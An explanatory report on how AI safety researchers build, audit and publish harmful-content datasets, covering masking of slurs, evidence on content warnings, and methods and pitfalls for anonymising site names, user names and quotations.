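# Safe handling of harmful-content datasets in AI safety research

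## What is a harmful-content dataset, and whom can it harm?

A harmful-content dataset is a collection that contains abusive, sexual, weapons-related or similar material, whether by design or by accident. AI safety researchers build and study these datasets because language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, are exposed to such material in both training and use. Their training text comes largely from the open web, and users later send them threats, sexual requests and questions about weapons. Researchers need examples of hate speech to train a filter for it, and they need dangerous requests to test whether a chatbot refuses them.

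The material in a harmful-content dataset can hurt the people it insults or names, those who read it for work, and readers of the resulting paper. If a text teaches something dangerous, it can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the research.

A few technical terms recur in this subject. A token is a string, often a word or part of one, that a language model processes as one unit. An annotator is a person who reads or views items and labels them, for example as hateful or not. A classifier is a program that assigns such labels automatically, usually after learning from labelled examples. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. A training corpus is the text from which a model learns.

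### The main kinds of dataset

Researchers use labelled hate speech to train classifiers and to test how reliable they are. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) sampled 540,000 tweets from all those posted publicly on a single day in September 2022. Three trained native speakers labelled each one. Across eight languages, an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful, so for every hateful tweet in a random sample the annotators had to read about 340 others. On this realistic mix of posts, no classifier could catch most of the hate without also flagging a great deal of harmless text, a problem that smaller, hand-picked collections had obscured. The better classifiers did rank about half of the hateful tweets within the top 3.2% of their scores, which is good enough to decide what human moderators should read first.

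Chat logs record what people ask of chatbots when no researcher has set the task. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations with five chatbots by searching internet archives for links that users had chosen to make public. On all five services, replies tended to be more toxic in conversations where users' messages were more toxic. Invented test prompts would probably not have revealed this pattern. The amount of harmful content found in such a log depends partly on the automatic detector used, as one flagged 2.9% of users' messages and another flagged 4.1%.

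An older and larger log, WildChat, holds about 4.7 million conversations from people who agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. For *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) extracted 275,635 story requests from it. A language model labelled 43.5% of them as explicit. The chatbots had refused about 23% of the explicit requests and 1.9% of the rest.

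Refusal prompts are requests, written or collected for testing, that a safe model should decline. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the nonprofit association MLCommons with 24,000 such prompts in 12 hazard categories, including hate, child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons. A much smaller set can also expose a serious gap. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) put 100 harmful requests to four freely downloadable models in both English and Somali. The models refused between 83% and 100% of the English versions but only 5% to 60% of the Somali ones. Refusal did not carry over into Somali, but most of the failures were incoherent or off-topic answers, so the failure rate overstates how often the models gave dangerous help.

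The last kind is web text gathered to train models. Its builders usually select sources, identify the language, filter for quality and safety, and remove duplicates (*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, 2026), but much harmful text remains. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label three million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and two filtered corpora, C4 and FineWeb. They estimated that 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages were toxic, compared with 2.1% for C4 and 3.9% for FineWeb. On 491 pages that experts had labelled by hand, the model found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it labelled toxic were toxic. That test set deliberately included many harmful pages, so false alarms may make up a larger share of the pages flagged in an ordinary sample of the web.

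Safety work needs audits of this sort to remove harmful material before a model learns from it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed documents related to biological threats from training text. They used a blocklist to flag documents and passed all of them to a classifier. They had trained the classifier partly on examples labelled by experts, so they first had to put together a small collection of hazardous text.

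### Three questions about harm

Much of this report's vocabulary comes from a framework developed for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. In *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022) pointed out that chemists have safety protocols for poisonous gases, while researchers who handle hazardous language had nothing comparable. They proposed describing any project along three axes: the type of harm, whether the researchers sought the harmful content, and whom it affects.

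Kirk and colleagues concentrate on hate speech, abuse, threats, misinformation, propaganda and demeaning stereotypes. They don't attempt a complete list of harms because new kinds keep appearing, and the same words do different damage depending on who writes them, whom they are about, and who reads them. They cite work in which men and political conservatives found hateful material less disturbing than women and liberals did, and in which annotators with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black language as less toxic. A dataset's labels therefore depend partly on who the annotators are. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the people subjected to such content should direct the judgement of what counts as harmful, which is a demanding standard for a project that hires whichever annotators it can find.

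Harmful content is "sought" when a study sets out to collect it, as when a team compiles a hate speech dataset, and "unsought" when people come across it while doing something else. Sought content is more concentrated, so it exposes people to more harmful material, but they know what to expect and can prepare, which people who encounter unsought content cannot do.

Harmful content also turns up in datasets where few would expect it. BabyLM is a research contest for models trained on small amounts of text, and its corpus is meant to reflect what a child might encounter. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the organisers reported that later analysis had found racist and sexualised sentences in the corpus, and more toxic text than in the training data of some larger models. They released a cleaned version.

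A project can move from one side of this axis to the other. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an audit of Slovak web text, found several problem areas that consisted of adult spam. The team warned the native speaker who had to read the documents to expect explicit material, and allowed them to skip any document or stop altogether. Anyone who samples raw web text can now predict roughly what will be in it, so not having sought harmful content is a weak excuse for being unprepared.

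The third axis, who is affected, has three groups. Data subjects are the people who wrote, are named in or are depicted in the data. A dataset can harm them by what it contains, for instance when a group appears mainly in stereotypes, and a paper that carelessly reproduces this material repeats the insult to a new audience. A dataset can also harm them by omission, so deleting everything suspicious is not a neutral default. A blocklist that includes the word "gay" may delete pages on which gay people discuss their own health, and Mendu and colleagues note that keyword tools can flag a medical article on suicide prevention as toxic.

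Engineers who inspect a file to find a bug read the same posts as annotators, and so do authors who pick examples for a paper. Repeated exposure can cause vicarious trauma, which is lasting distress from other people's suffering. Publication also brings risks. After a paper on online misogyny appeared, strangers abused its authors by name, published their personal information and complained to their funders.

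The remaining group is readers, including peer reviewers and conference audiences, who may not have chosen the topic. Kirk and colleagues wrote a checklist called HarmCheck to protect readers and to make teams record what they did to protect everyone else.

These groups do not clearly include the public. Kirk and colleagues discuss harm to society, but they mostly mean false claims and unjust portrayals, and they leave aside the harm done by models trained on the data. Weapons-related text, by contrast, can be dangerous because it is true. Philosophers and biosecurity researchers call this an information hazard, a risk that true information will spread and help someone do harm. The people harmed may never have heard of the dataset.

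The AILuminate guidance for annotators allows a chatbot to give generic, high-level information that anyone could look up, but not obscure or non-public knowledge that would enable a crime. It also counts assembling available facts into a plan of action as going beyond common knowledge. By the same reasoning, a collection of individually unremarkable documents, sorted by how useful they would be to an attacker, can be more hazardous than any one of them.

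### Why one set of precautions does not fit all

Abusive text, sexual text and weapons-related text cause harm in different ways, so a safeguard that works against one may do nothing against another. The table separates child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from other sexual content because the law treats it very differently.

| Category | Main harm | Who is most at risk | Main safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
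| Abusive text | Distress and degradation | The people it targets, annotators, readers | Masked slurs, limited exposure, warnings |
| Sexual text about adults | Loss of privacy | People named or depicted | Removal of identifying details |
| CSAM | Sexual abuse of a child; possession is itself a crime in most countries | The child; legally, whoever holds the file | No collection; automatic comparison with fingerprints of known illegal files |
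| Weapons-related text | Usable knowledge | The public | Restricted access, no technical detail in print |

The harm abusive text can do depends on how much of it a person reads and how it is worded. Researchers can write "[IDENTITY] are [SLUR]" in a paper without losing much of the argument, because readers need only the structure of the sentence.

Sexual text is a more mixed case. Ghosh and colleagues class sexual content as a contextual hazard, meaning that it may be wanted in one product and unacceptable in another made for children. Many adult readers will not be distressed by it, but it can harm a person whose name or private life appears in it, and a content warning does not protect that person. Possessing CSAM is itself an offence, however carefully the file is handled. The AILuminate rules make a similar distinction, allowing a chatbot to describe violent crime as long as it does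 not encourage or assist it, but never to describe the sexual abuse of a child.

A document about weapons may be hazardous even if it is too dry to upset anyone. Masking single words does little to make it safer, because the hazard lies in how the facts fit together. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which deals with knowledge that serves both legitimate science and misuse, argues that keyword rules cannot separate hazardous from harmless texts because the two share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. The same problem seems to appear in Mendu and colleagues' figures for other practical wrongdoing. Toxic sexual pages made up 2.2% of their Common Crawl sample but only 0.5% of C4, whose builders had filtered on sexual and hateful keywords. For pages promoting illegal activities such as fraud and drug dealing, the shares were 0.8% and 0.7%. Pornography's distinctive vocabulary makes it easier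 to filter by keyword than a guide to fraud, which reads much like an article about banking.

Real datasets usually fit more than one row of the table. *GENDIS* (2026) is a labelled collection of YouTube comments on gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria. The team warned its annotators about misogyny, transphobia, sexualised language and references to violence, and acknowledged that the comments could identify the people who wrote them. A project like this needs the precautions for both abuse and privacy, and a single comment may require both.

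### What hiding costs

Most of these safeguards work by withholding something, and whatever a team withholds, others cannot check. This tension runs through the whole subject.

Dahir printed no harmful prompts or model answers, and kept the raw answers private in case some contained harmful content. Another language model labelled 766 of the 800 answers as refusals, compliance or unclear output. Its safety layer blocked it from labelling the other 34, so Dahir labelled those by hand. Dahir also re-read a sample and agreed with the model in all 74 cases that could be compared, but could see the model's labels while doing so. Outsiders have to take these readings on trust, but they can repeat the experiment because the prompts, code and exact settings are public, which makes up for much of the lost transparency.

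Tonneau and colleagues released their annotations with tweet IDs but without the text, in line with the platform's terms. Anyone with access to the platform can look up the tweets that still exist. Five months after posting, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone. Sharing only IDs avoids redistributing the text of deleted tweets, but as more tweets disappear, fewer labels can be checked against the text.

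MLCommons published a tenth of AILuminate's practice prompts and keeps the official test set confidential. This is to prevent developers from tuning their models to the questions, and has little to do with harm to readers. The models that grade the answers are also confidential, so outsiders have limited means of contesting a grade.

WildChat shows most plainly what researchers lose when toxic conversations are removed. The version described in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) contains 3.20 million conversations, after the removal of 1.54 million toxic ones. The removed conversations made up almost a third of the log and would be the most useful part for studying misuse. Deshmukh and colleagues still found many erotic and explicit prompts in the part labelled non-toxic. They applied no further toxicity filters, printed only paraphrased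 examples and made no attempt to link conversations to real people. They defend public logs by arguing that the alternative is company reports with aggregate figures, which nobody outside the company can verify.

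## How should harmful language be shown to readers?

An author discussing an abusive message can quote it in full, star out some letters, replace the worst words with placeholders, paraphrase it, or leave it out. The table applies each option to an invented message. "Skelvin" is an invented slur for people from an island, and Eastvale is an invented town.

| Option | What the reader sees | What it preserves | What it loses |
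| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full quotation | "Go home, you filthy skelvin, nobody in Eastvale wants you." | Everything | Any protection for readers or for the writer's privacy |
| Starred letters | "Go home, you filthy sk*lvin, nobody in Eastvale wants you." | Wording and tone | The slur itself, for readers who don't already know it |
| Placeholders | "Go home, you filthy [SLUR], nobody in [PLACE] wants you." | Sentence structure and the presence of a slur | Which group the message attacks, and how badly |
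| Paraphrase | The writer insults a migrant with a slur and tells them to leave town. | The gist | Tone, and any wording a reader could check |
| Omission | Some messages in the dataset are hostile to migrants. | The finding | The evidence for it |

Kirk and colleagues recommend placeholders to avoid repeating the insult against a particular group. But a mild nickname for a nationality and the worst racial slur both become "[SLUR]", so readers can't judge whether an annotator or a classifier labelled the message sensibly.

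Authors can also write new messages that resemble the real ones. One of Kirk and colleagues' worked examples is a dataset of emoji-based hate made up entirely of synthetic messages, so quoting one in full exposes no real writer. Authors who quote real messages need to mask names and addresses separately. However, authors who invent messages may unintentionally write ones that suit their argument.

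### How papers mask slurs and profanity

The best evidence on what researchers do comes from *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing Scientific Publications* (Nozza and Hovy, 2023). It surveys 150 papers containing profanity from the 2021 conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main scholarly body, and from the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH). Nozza and Hovy found the papers largely by searching for asterisks and hash signs, so the survey is better evidence of how authors mask profanity than of how often they mask it.

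Authors who masked offensive words all used asterisks, but they differed in which letters and words they masked. Some replaced the first vowel, some replaced two letters, and others replaced the opening letter. One paper masked the same word in two ways, one of which could also be read as "putty". Another reduced a quoted sentence to "All you n* and s*", which readers are unlikely to decode. Some authors masked "dumb" and "queer", which are insults only in certain contexts, while others masked one slur and printed another in full. Nozza and Hovy also list 17 papers that masked nothing, including one of Nozza's own.

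Fewer than 20% of papers warned readers about offensive content. The warnings appeared before the abstract, after it, in a footnote or under a table. Most papers with a warning did no masking, and many authors seem to have treated the warning as a substitute for it. Nozza and Hovy recommend using both, with the warning in italics at the end of the abstract.

Authors usually masked English words but not words in other languages, perhaps because they found foreign profanities less hurtful, Nozza and Hovy suggest. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey on later papers, but individual cases show that masking is still uneven. *Fietje* (2024), which describes a Dutch language model, printed a long blocklist of Dutch insults, including racial slurs, under a one-line warning. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* printed offensive Chinese terms, glossed some in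 English, and cautioned that many have no literal translation. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) masked the slurs in its list of hate terms but not the English swear words in its list of profanities.

Some publishers and venues have rules. The WOAH (2026) call for papers states that all submissions should follow the workshop's policies. Under its *Inappropriate Content Policy*, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher of computing research, can require authors to change or remove offensive material before publication. Rules alone are weak evidence that practice has changed, though, because Nozza and Hovy found no consistency even though, as they noted, certain venues had already set standards.

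### The first-vowel rule and the readers it is meant to help

Nozza and Hovy propose replacing only the first vowel of an offensive word with an asterisk, as in "sh*t". In a compound, the asterisk goes in the offensive part, as in "femin*zis". The rule deliberately hides very little so that readers who don't know the word can find out what it means. Nozza and Hovy are at least as concerned about these readers as about those who know the word and would rather not see it. Most discussions of masking focus on the second group.

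Schools do not teach profanity, so people who learned English as a foreign language may never have seen the word that the asterisks mask. They can't look it up without guessing it first. Many slurs also depend on local history, and a reader unfamiliar with American racism would find some almost impossible to work out from the first and last letters. Nozza and Hovy, who are not native English speakers, both report having had trouble identifying masked words. They invite native speakers to try decoding masked Danish, German and Italian insults. Similarly, nobody could recover the word masked as "sk*lvin" from its row in the table alone.

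Nozza and Hovy built PROF to go with the rule. It is a table of 203 entries: 50 in English, 48 in Spanish, 44 in French, 42 in Italian and 19 in German. Each entry gives the word, its masked form, its language, its part of speech and a link to its meaning, usually in the multilingual dictionary BabelNet. The English entries came from the surveyed papers and cover only 37 distinct words, since one word can be a noun, a verb and an adverb. Nozza and Hovy used BabelNet to find related words in the other four languages and filtered the results through an existing lexicon of hurtful terms. Native speakers then removed anything that was not clearly profane and added an average of four words that the search had missed.

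The accompanying software can mask a text automatically and restore the masked words. A foreign reader can recover a word that a paper has starred if the word is in the table and the author followed the rule. The table will cover new slurs and other languages only if researchers submit entries for them. The rule also treats all profanity alike, although Nozza and Hovy acknowledge that many readers accept a common swear word and very few accept the worst racial slur.

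### Does masking understate the abuse?

Some scholars object to any softening. Nozza and Hovy cite Emma Jane, who studies online misogyny and argued in 2014 that researchers should report abusive messages uncensored, because euphemisms and generic descriptions cannot convey the hostility. A reader who learns that a journalist received "sexually explicit threats" may picture something far milder than the actual messages. Nozza and Hovy accept much of this argument. They say scholars are responsible for reporting hate speech "as severe as it is", and they criticise choosing only examples without profanity, which gives a false picture of the dataset.

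This is a strong argument against paraphrase and omission, a fairly strong one against placeholders, and a much weaker one against replacing one letter with a star. "Go home, you filthy sk*lvin" keeps the order to leave, the contempt and the slur, at least for readers who know the word. Honesty about severity also doesn't require many examples. One or two quotations can show what the messages are like, and counts can show how common they are. Kirk and colleagues ask authors to justify every harmful example, since reviewers may otherwise object to the quotations as gratuitous.

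A mask light enough to show how severe a word is also preserves much of its power to hurt. Nozza and Hovy concede that readers still decipher the word and that it still conveys a negative emotion. Neither they nor Kirk and colleagues tested whether replacing letters with asterisks reduces anyone's distress, so the claim that it protects readers is plausible but unproven. The other reasons for masking are courtesy, a professional appearance and a wish to avoid adding more slurs to the internet, where a paper may become training text for a language model.

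Masking can also make results harder to reproduce. Language software often ignores a word masked with asterisks or treats it as unknown, so a researcher who pastes a masked example into a classifier may get a different result from the published one. Other researchers therefore need access to the original wording, normally through the dataset, even if the paper prints only the masked version.

### Four steps and a checklist

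Kirk and colleagues think it is safest to print no harmful examples, but accept that a precise argument sometimes needs them. For those cases they adapted four steps from journalism: preview, distance, disclaim and respect. Authors who use their checklist, HarmCheck, first state how they identified and reduced risks during the research, then write a short statement on each step.

The opening statement, the "risk of harm protocol", lists the specific risks, the people who face them and the measures that protected researchers and annotators. In one worked example, a team auditing a collection of captioned images found pornography and racist slurs. They held regular check-ins, took turns with the worst material and worked away from shared offices so that nobody would see the screen by accident.

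Preview means telling readers what is coming. HarmCheck covers whether a clearly visible warning appears at least a page before the first harmful example, and whether warnings on individual sections or tables describe the nature of the harm. Authors should keep harmful examples off the first page, where readers would see them before they could decide whether to read on. The image auditors blurred their pictures and moved them to an appendix behind a blank page.

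Authors should distance themselves from the abuse they quote by making it obvious that they did not write it and do not share its views. Otherwise, a careless reader can attribute the words to them, and a hostile reader can use a screenshot to do the same. Authors should quote as little as possible and format every example in the same distinctive way, for instance with a watermark or in grey type, which also makes it less prominent. The emoji paper printed its full examples in grey, under a warning that directed readers to masked versions elsewhere. This is a good solution because readers who skip the full examples still get the information.

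Disclaim applies mainly to misinformation and is optional in HarmCheck. A placeholder does not correct a false claim about vaccines, so the author should say that the claim is false, state what is true and give a reference. Under HarmCheck, authors should also give the source of a quotation. A vague description such as "From a Twitter user, November 2020" may be enough where a precise one would identify the writer.

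Out of respect for the people in the data, authors should minimise slurs aimed at them, remove identifying details and avoid describing a group in the terms its abusers use. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which terms those are, particularly when a group has reclaimed a slur. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which studies automated moderation of reclaimed slurs, states that its authors belong to communities that have reclaimed the words it studies. Replacing letters in such a word with asterisks marks it as an insult, which the people who use it about themselves may reject.

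Kirk and colleagues intend HarmCheck to start a discussion and warn against treating it as a compliance form. A completed checklist records that a team took precautions, but it can't show that those precautions worked. For content warnings, at least, there is experimental evidence on whether they work.

### Do content warnings protect readers?

Psychologists often call content warnings "trigger warnings", a name that comes from the treatment of trauma. *Typology of content warnings and trigger warnings*, a systematic review, prefers "content warning" because triggers vary between traumatised people and are hard to predict.

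*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the experimental studies available at the time. According to *Caution*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science (APS), there were 12 studies, and most included people with and without a history of trauma. The table gives the number of studies behind each outcome in that summary. The effect sizes are from the 2022 preprint, as reported by Life in Mind under the same title. The effect size, *d*, is the difference between warned and unwarned people in standard deviations.

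| Outcome | Studies | Effect (*d*) | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anxiety before seeing the material | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress after seeing it | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoidance of the material | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Comprehension | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

If anxiety follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.43 means that about two-thirds of warned people were more anxious beforehand than the average unwarned person. The interval is wide, so the true effect could be much smaller. The interval for distress afterwards is narrower and allows only a very small effect in either direction. According to the published abstract, warnings either made no difference to avoidance or, in certain circumstances, made people more likely to look.

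Some of this research could not have shown whether warnings help people avoid distressing material, which is the benefit that defenders of warnings care about most. In the six experiments of *Trigger Warnings Are Trivially Helpful at Reducing Negative Affect*, everyone saw the material, whether or not they had received a warning, so the experiments could test only whether a warning prepares people for it.

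In a later study outside the laboratory, Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a week-long diary of the warnings they saw and what they did next. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning went on to view the content, mostly out of curiosity, and people with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid it. The study had no comparison group without warnings, so it can't show whether the warnings changed what people chose to view. It does cast doubt on people's predictions about themselves, such as those in *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, where 48% of students thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material.

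The wording of a warning may also matter. *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) describes a trial in which Hannah Willems and colleagues showed 143 adults a 12-minute film of violence and a fatal car crash. Beforehand, one group read a detailed warning about the violence and the reactions it might cause, another read a vague warning that the film might be distressing, and a third saw only an age restriction. Anxiety was similar in all three groups, but over the next three days the people given the vague warning had more unwanted memories of the film than those given the detailed one. The age-restriction group showed no such increase.

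Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues (2026) conclude in the abstract of *How to Design a Trigger Warning* that warnings are most beneficial when they specify the content and the likely reactions. "Beneficial" seems generous, because the reported trial shows that a detailed warning is better than a vague one, but not that it is better than none. The trial also doesn't show whether naming the content or naming the reactions made the difference, because the detailed warning did both.

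None of these studies tested a warning on a research paper. Films of violence are probably more upsetting than a few quoted messages, and someone reading about hate speech for work differs from a student in an experiment. *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* reports an older trial that is somewhat closer because it used written material. In that trial, 123 undergraduates read a positive, negative or neutral warning before a passage about physical and sexual assault. Their distress was highest immediately afterwards and lower at two and fourteen days, whichever warning they had read. A few quotations are therefore unlikely to do most readers lasting harm, though participants who met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder reported more distress throughout.

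### Warnings as a matter of choice

The usual reply to these findings is that warnings are meant to give people a choice, which is worth having even if it makes nobody feel better. Boyle, McCarry and House (2025) make a version of this case for university teaching in *To Warn or Not to Warn*. They object that the experiments measure how isolated individuals respond to an extract, whereas people on a course decide when and how to engage with difficult material. In their survey of 525 tutors, 77% gave advance notice of content routinely or sometimes. They also spoke to 11 student survivors of gender-based violence, who typically used the notices to prepare for the material and valued ones that were clear, consistent and proportionate.

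Boyle and colleagues also suggest that more anxiety beforehand might mean a warning is working, if people brace themselves and then suffer less. They cite one study with that pattern, but the pooled result for distress is close to zero, which counts against this interpretation. The argument that warnings give readers a choice is stronger, because it doesn't depend on distress. The finding that nearly everyone looks doesn't refute it either, since a person who reads on after a warning has still agreed to do so.

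Warnings are less effective at showing care. According to *Trigger warnings fall flat, but safe spaces build trust in the classroom* (2025), Flinders University's summary of an experiment with 738 American students, messages about a safe space built trust in the instructor, but trigger warnings did not. In the film trial, people in all three groups felt highly respected, even those who received only an age restriction, so that result can't be attributed to the warnings.

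To give readers a choice about seeing harmful language, a paper needs more than a line saying that some readers may find the content offensive. Readers need to know what is coming and be able to follow the paper without it. Peer reviewers still have little choice, because they have to assess every page. Nozza and Hovy insist that people who would rather not read abuse, especially members of the groups it targets, should still be able to do research on it. An author with six messages like the one about Eastvale could put them in an appendix and write: "Appendix B quotes six messages that insult migrants, with slurs starred. The main text does not depend on it."

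## How are site names, addresses and user names masked, and when does masking fail?

Starring out the slurs in those six messages does not protect the people who wrote them. Anyone can paste the rest of a message into a search engine and may find the original post, the writer's user name and everything else they have posted under it. Reagle (2022) points out in *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research* that exposure can lead to harassment or force someone to give up a longtime pseudonym, even if nobody learns their real name. Reagle knew of no one who had been harmed in this way by a research report, but such harm could easily go unnoticed.

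Authors also mask addresses to avoid sending visitors to a harmful site, or just to stop readers from opening it by accident. To prevent accidental clicks, an author only has to write the address so that software doesn't turn it into a link. A curious reader can still retype the address, so keeping visitors away requires leaving out the site's name. Protecting a person is harder still, because someone who already knows a lot about that person may be willing to search for them.

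Suppose a dataset on online harassment contains this invented record:

- User name: marsh_kettle91
- Address: `https://forum.example.com/eastvale/post/20417`
- Quotation: "Go home, you filthy skelvin, nobody in Eastvale wants you."
- Date: 14 March 2025

The table shows what each of the usual methods does to it.

| Method | Result | What it hides, and from whom | Analysis still possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
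| Defanging | `hxxps://forum[.]example[.]com/eastvale/post/20417` | Nothing from a human reader; software no longer makes a link | Everything |
| Cutting to the domain | `example.com` | The individual post, from casual readers | Counts per site |
| Category label | [HARASSMENT FORUM] | The site, from most readers | Counts per category |
| Numbered placeholder | [SITE-12], [USER-7] | The names, from people without the list | Counts per site or user |
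| Plain hash | A 64-character code | The names, from people who don't try to undo it | Counts, and matching with other datasets |
| Keyed hash | A 64-character code | The names, from people without the key | Counts, and matching between holders of the key |
| Suppression of small counts | "Fewer than 10 posts" | Rare sites and people, from readers with some local knowledge | Totals and larger groups |
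| Paraphrase | "The writer insults a migrant with a slur and tells them to leave town." | The wording, from search engines | Themes, but not word choice |

### Clicks and visitors

Defanging comes from computer security, where analysts exchange the addresses of malicious sites and don't want email programs to make them clickable. They often write "hxxp" for "http" and put brackets round the dots, but habits vary, so software has difficulty restoring the originals. *Safe-IOC Sharing* (Grimminck, 2026) proposes a single transformation for everyone to use, and its inverse. (An IOC, or indicator of compromise, is a piece of data associated with malicious activity, such as an address.) The proposal is a draft specification, not an Internet Standard. In the March version, Grimminck states that the goal is "not to conceal the content from human readers".

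Defanging is meant to be reversible, so it does not prevent re-identification. A reader can repair the address in the record by hand in a few seconds and find the post and its author. Defanging works well for a team's internal lists, where colleagues need the exact address but don't want to open it by mistake. In a published paper, however, it still lets every reader find the forum.

Cutting the address to its domain removes the part that leads to a single post, so the record no longer points directly to the user marsh_kettle91. A bare post number would still lead to the post. Software can't just keep the last two parts of the domain name, because that would shorten many British companies' addresses to "co.uk". Common Crawl (2026) groups the addresses in its archive using the public suffix list, a shared list of the endings under which people can register names. However, the domain remains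 visible, and some domains are people's names, as with a performer's own site or a blog under its writer's surname.

To avoid advertising a site at all, the author has to replace its name. A category label such as "harassment forum" is enough if the paper reports only how much of its harmful text came from such forums, but readers can't tell from it whether the text came from one forum or two hundred. Numbered placeholders let readers tell the sites apart, because every record from the same site has the same number. Assigning the numbers at random is safer, because numbering the sites alphabetically or by size gives a clue to each name.

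Even a random placeholder can fail because of the figures printed beside it. If the dataset comes from a public web archive, anyone can count the pages for each domain, so an entry such as "[SITE-12], 48,213 pages" probably matches only one site, which a reader can then identify. "About 50,000 pages" fits more sites and is usually precise enough for the argument, though even a rounded figure may identify a very large site.

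### Why a plain hash of a domain hides almost nothing

A hash function turns any string into a code of fixed length. The same string always produces the same code, and with a good function nobody can calculate the string from the code. Hashing therefore seems well suited to masking site names, and two teams can compare hashed lists without exchanging the names themselves.

The weakness is that an outsider doesn't need to reverse the calculation. They can hash every domain they can think of and look for matching codes, and the number of domains is small by the standards of modern hardware. CircleID's *DNIB Reports 411.6 Million Domain Name Registrations in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the total at the end of September. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports a speed test in which one consumer graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, computed about 27.7 billion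 hashes a second with SHA-256, a widely used hash function. Trying every registered domain would therefore take:

411.6 million ÷ 27,700 million per second ≈ 0.015 seconds

An outsider can get a list of domains to try from Common Crawl, which offers 118.0 million entries as a free download. Hashing all of them would take about 4 milliseconds, much less time than loading the file. A slower hash function would not prevent this. In the same test, the card computed 304,800 hashes a second with bcrypt, which is deliberately slow to protect passwords. At that rate, hashing all registered domains would take less than 23 minutes.

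User names are somewhat harder to guess, but not hard enough for hashing to protect them. The card could try all of the roughly 2.8 trillion possible names of eight lower-case letters and digits with SHA-256 in under two minutes. The name marsh_kettle91 is too long to find that way, but many forums publish lists of their members, and hashing such a list takes almost no time. Full addresses can be found the same way, since a web archive supplies millions of real ones to try.

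A keyed hash removes this weakness by mixing a secret key into the calculation, usually with a standard method called HMAC. An outsider who guesses "example.com" can't check the guess without the key. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and the same graphics card would need more than 10²⁰ years to try them all. The protection fails if a team uses a short password as the key or leaves the key in the code it publishes. If a team uses the same key for two releases, outsiders can link records across them.

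Like [SITE-12], a keyed hash does not prevent the page-count attack, because every page from example.com still has the same code. Its advantage is that a team can add records later, or compare its data with a partner's, without maintaining a long list of names. A team that will never need to do either might as well use random numbers.

### Counts that point to one person

Readers can sometimes identify people in a dataset that contains no names. Reagle recalls a dataset of Facebook profiles that researchers released as anonymous, believing nobody could tell which university it came from. Once readers had worked out the university and the year group, they could recognise some students, for example because only one person in the data came from a particular country.

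The usual precaution is to replace counts below a threshold, such as 10, with "fewer than 10". Suppose marsh_kettle91 was the only person who posted about Eastvale in March 2025. Residents who saw the row "Eastvale, March 2025: 1 user" would learn that one of their neighbours had written the messages, and some might know which one. They would learn much less from "fewer than 10 users".

Readers can sometimes work out a suppressed count by subtraction. If a table gives 41 users for one town, 16 for another, "fewer than 10" for Eastvale and a total of 60, the Eastvale count must be 3. To prevent this, the author has to round the total or hide a second entry. Suppression also makes the data less fair, because the entries removed tend to be those for small minorities and rarely studied languages. A paper on abuse may therefore leave out the groups on which there is least evidence.

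### How often do disguised quotations lead back to their authors?

Authors reword quotations so that a search engine can't find the original. To test this, Reagle collected 22 research papers that quoted Reddit messages. Three quoted them word for word, almost always without user names, and 19 reported rewording them. Reagle searched for phrases of more than ten words with Google, Reddit's own search and RedditSearch, a service built on an independent archive of the site. The searches turned up original messages for all three word-for-word papers and for 11 of the 19 others.

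In a follow-up, *Spinning words as disguise*, Reagle and Gaur (2022) tested disguises made for the study. They ran ten phrases from Reddit posts labelled as fiction through two "word spinners", programs that spammers use to make copied text look original. They also asked 18 people, recruited largely through networks of internet researchers, to disguise three of the phrases by hand. They then checked the first page of Google results for each version. The first two rows of the table add up the figures for individual papers in Reagle's study, and the last two come from the follow-up.

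| Quotations | Number tested | Traced | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word for word, in 3 papers | 41 | 38 | 93% |
| Supposedly reworded, in 19 papers | about 135 | about 53 | 39% |
| Reworded by 18 people for the test | 54 | 7 | 13% |
| Reworded by software for the test | 20 | 3 | 15% |

The lower rates in the follow-up don't show that researchers have become better at disguising quotations, because the participants knew they were trying to defeat a search engine and only Google results counted. The published papers often revealed the subreddit or the year, which narrowed the search considerably, and several contained unaltered quotations. Even 13% is high for a paper with many quotations. If each of ten quotations has a 13% chance of being traced to its author, and the chances are independent, there is about a 75% chance that at least one will be.

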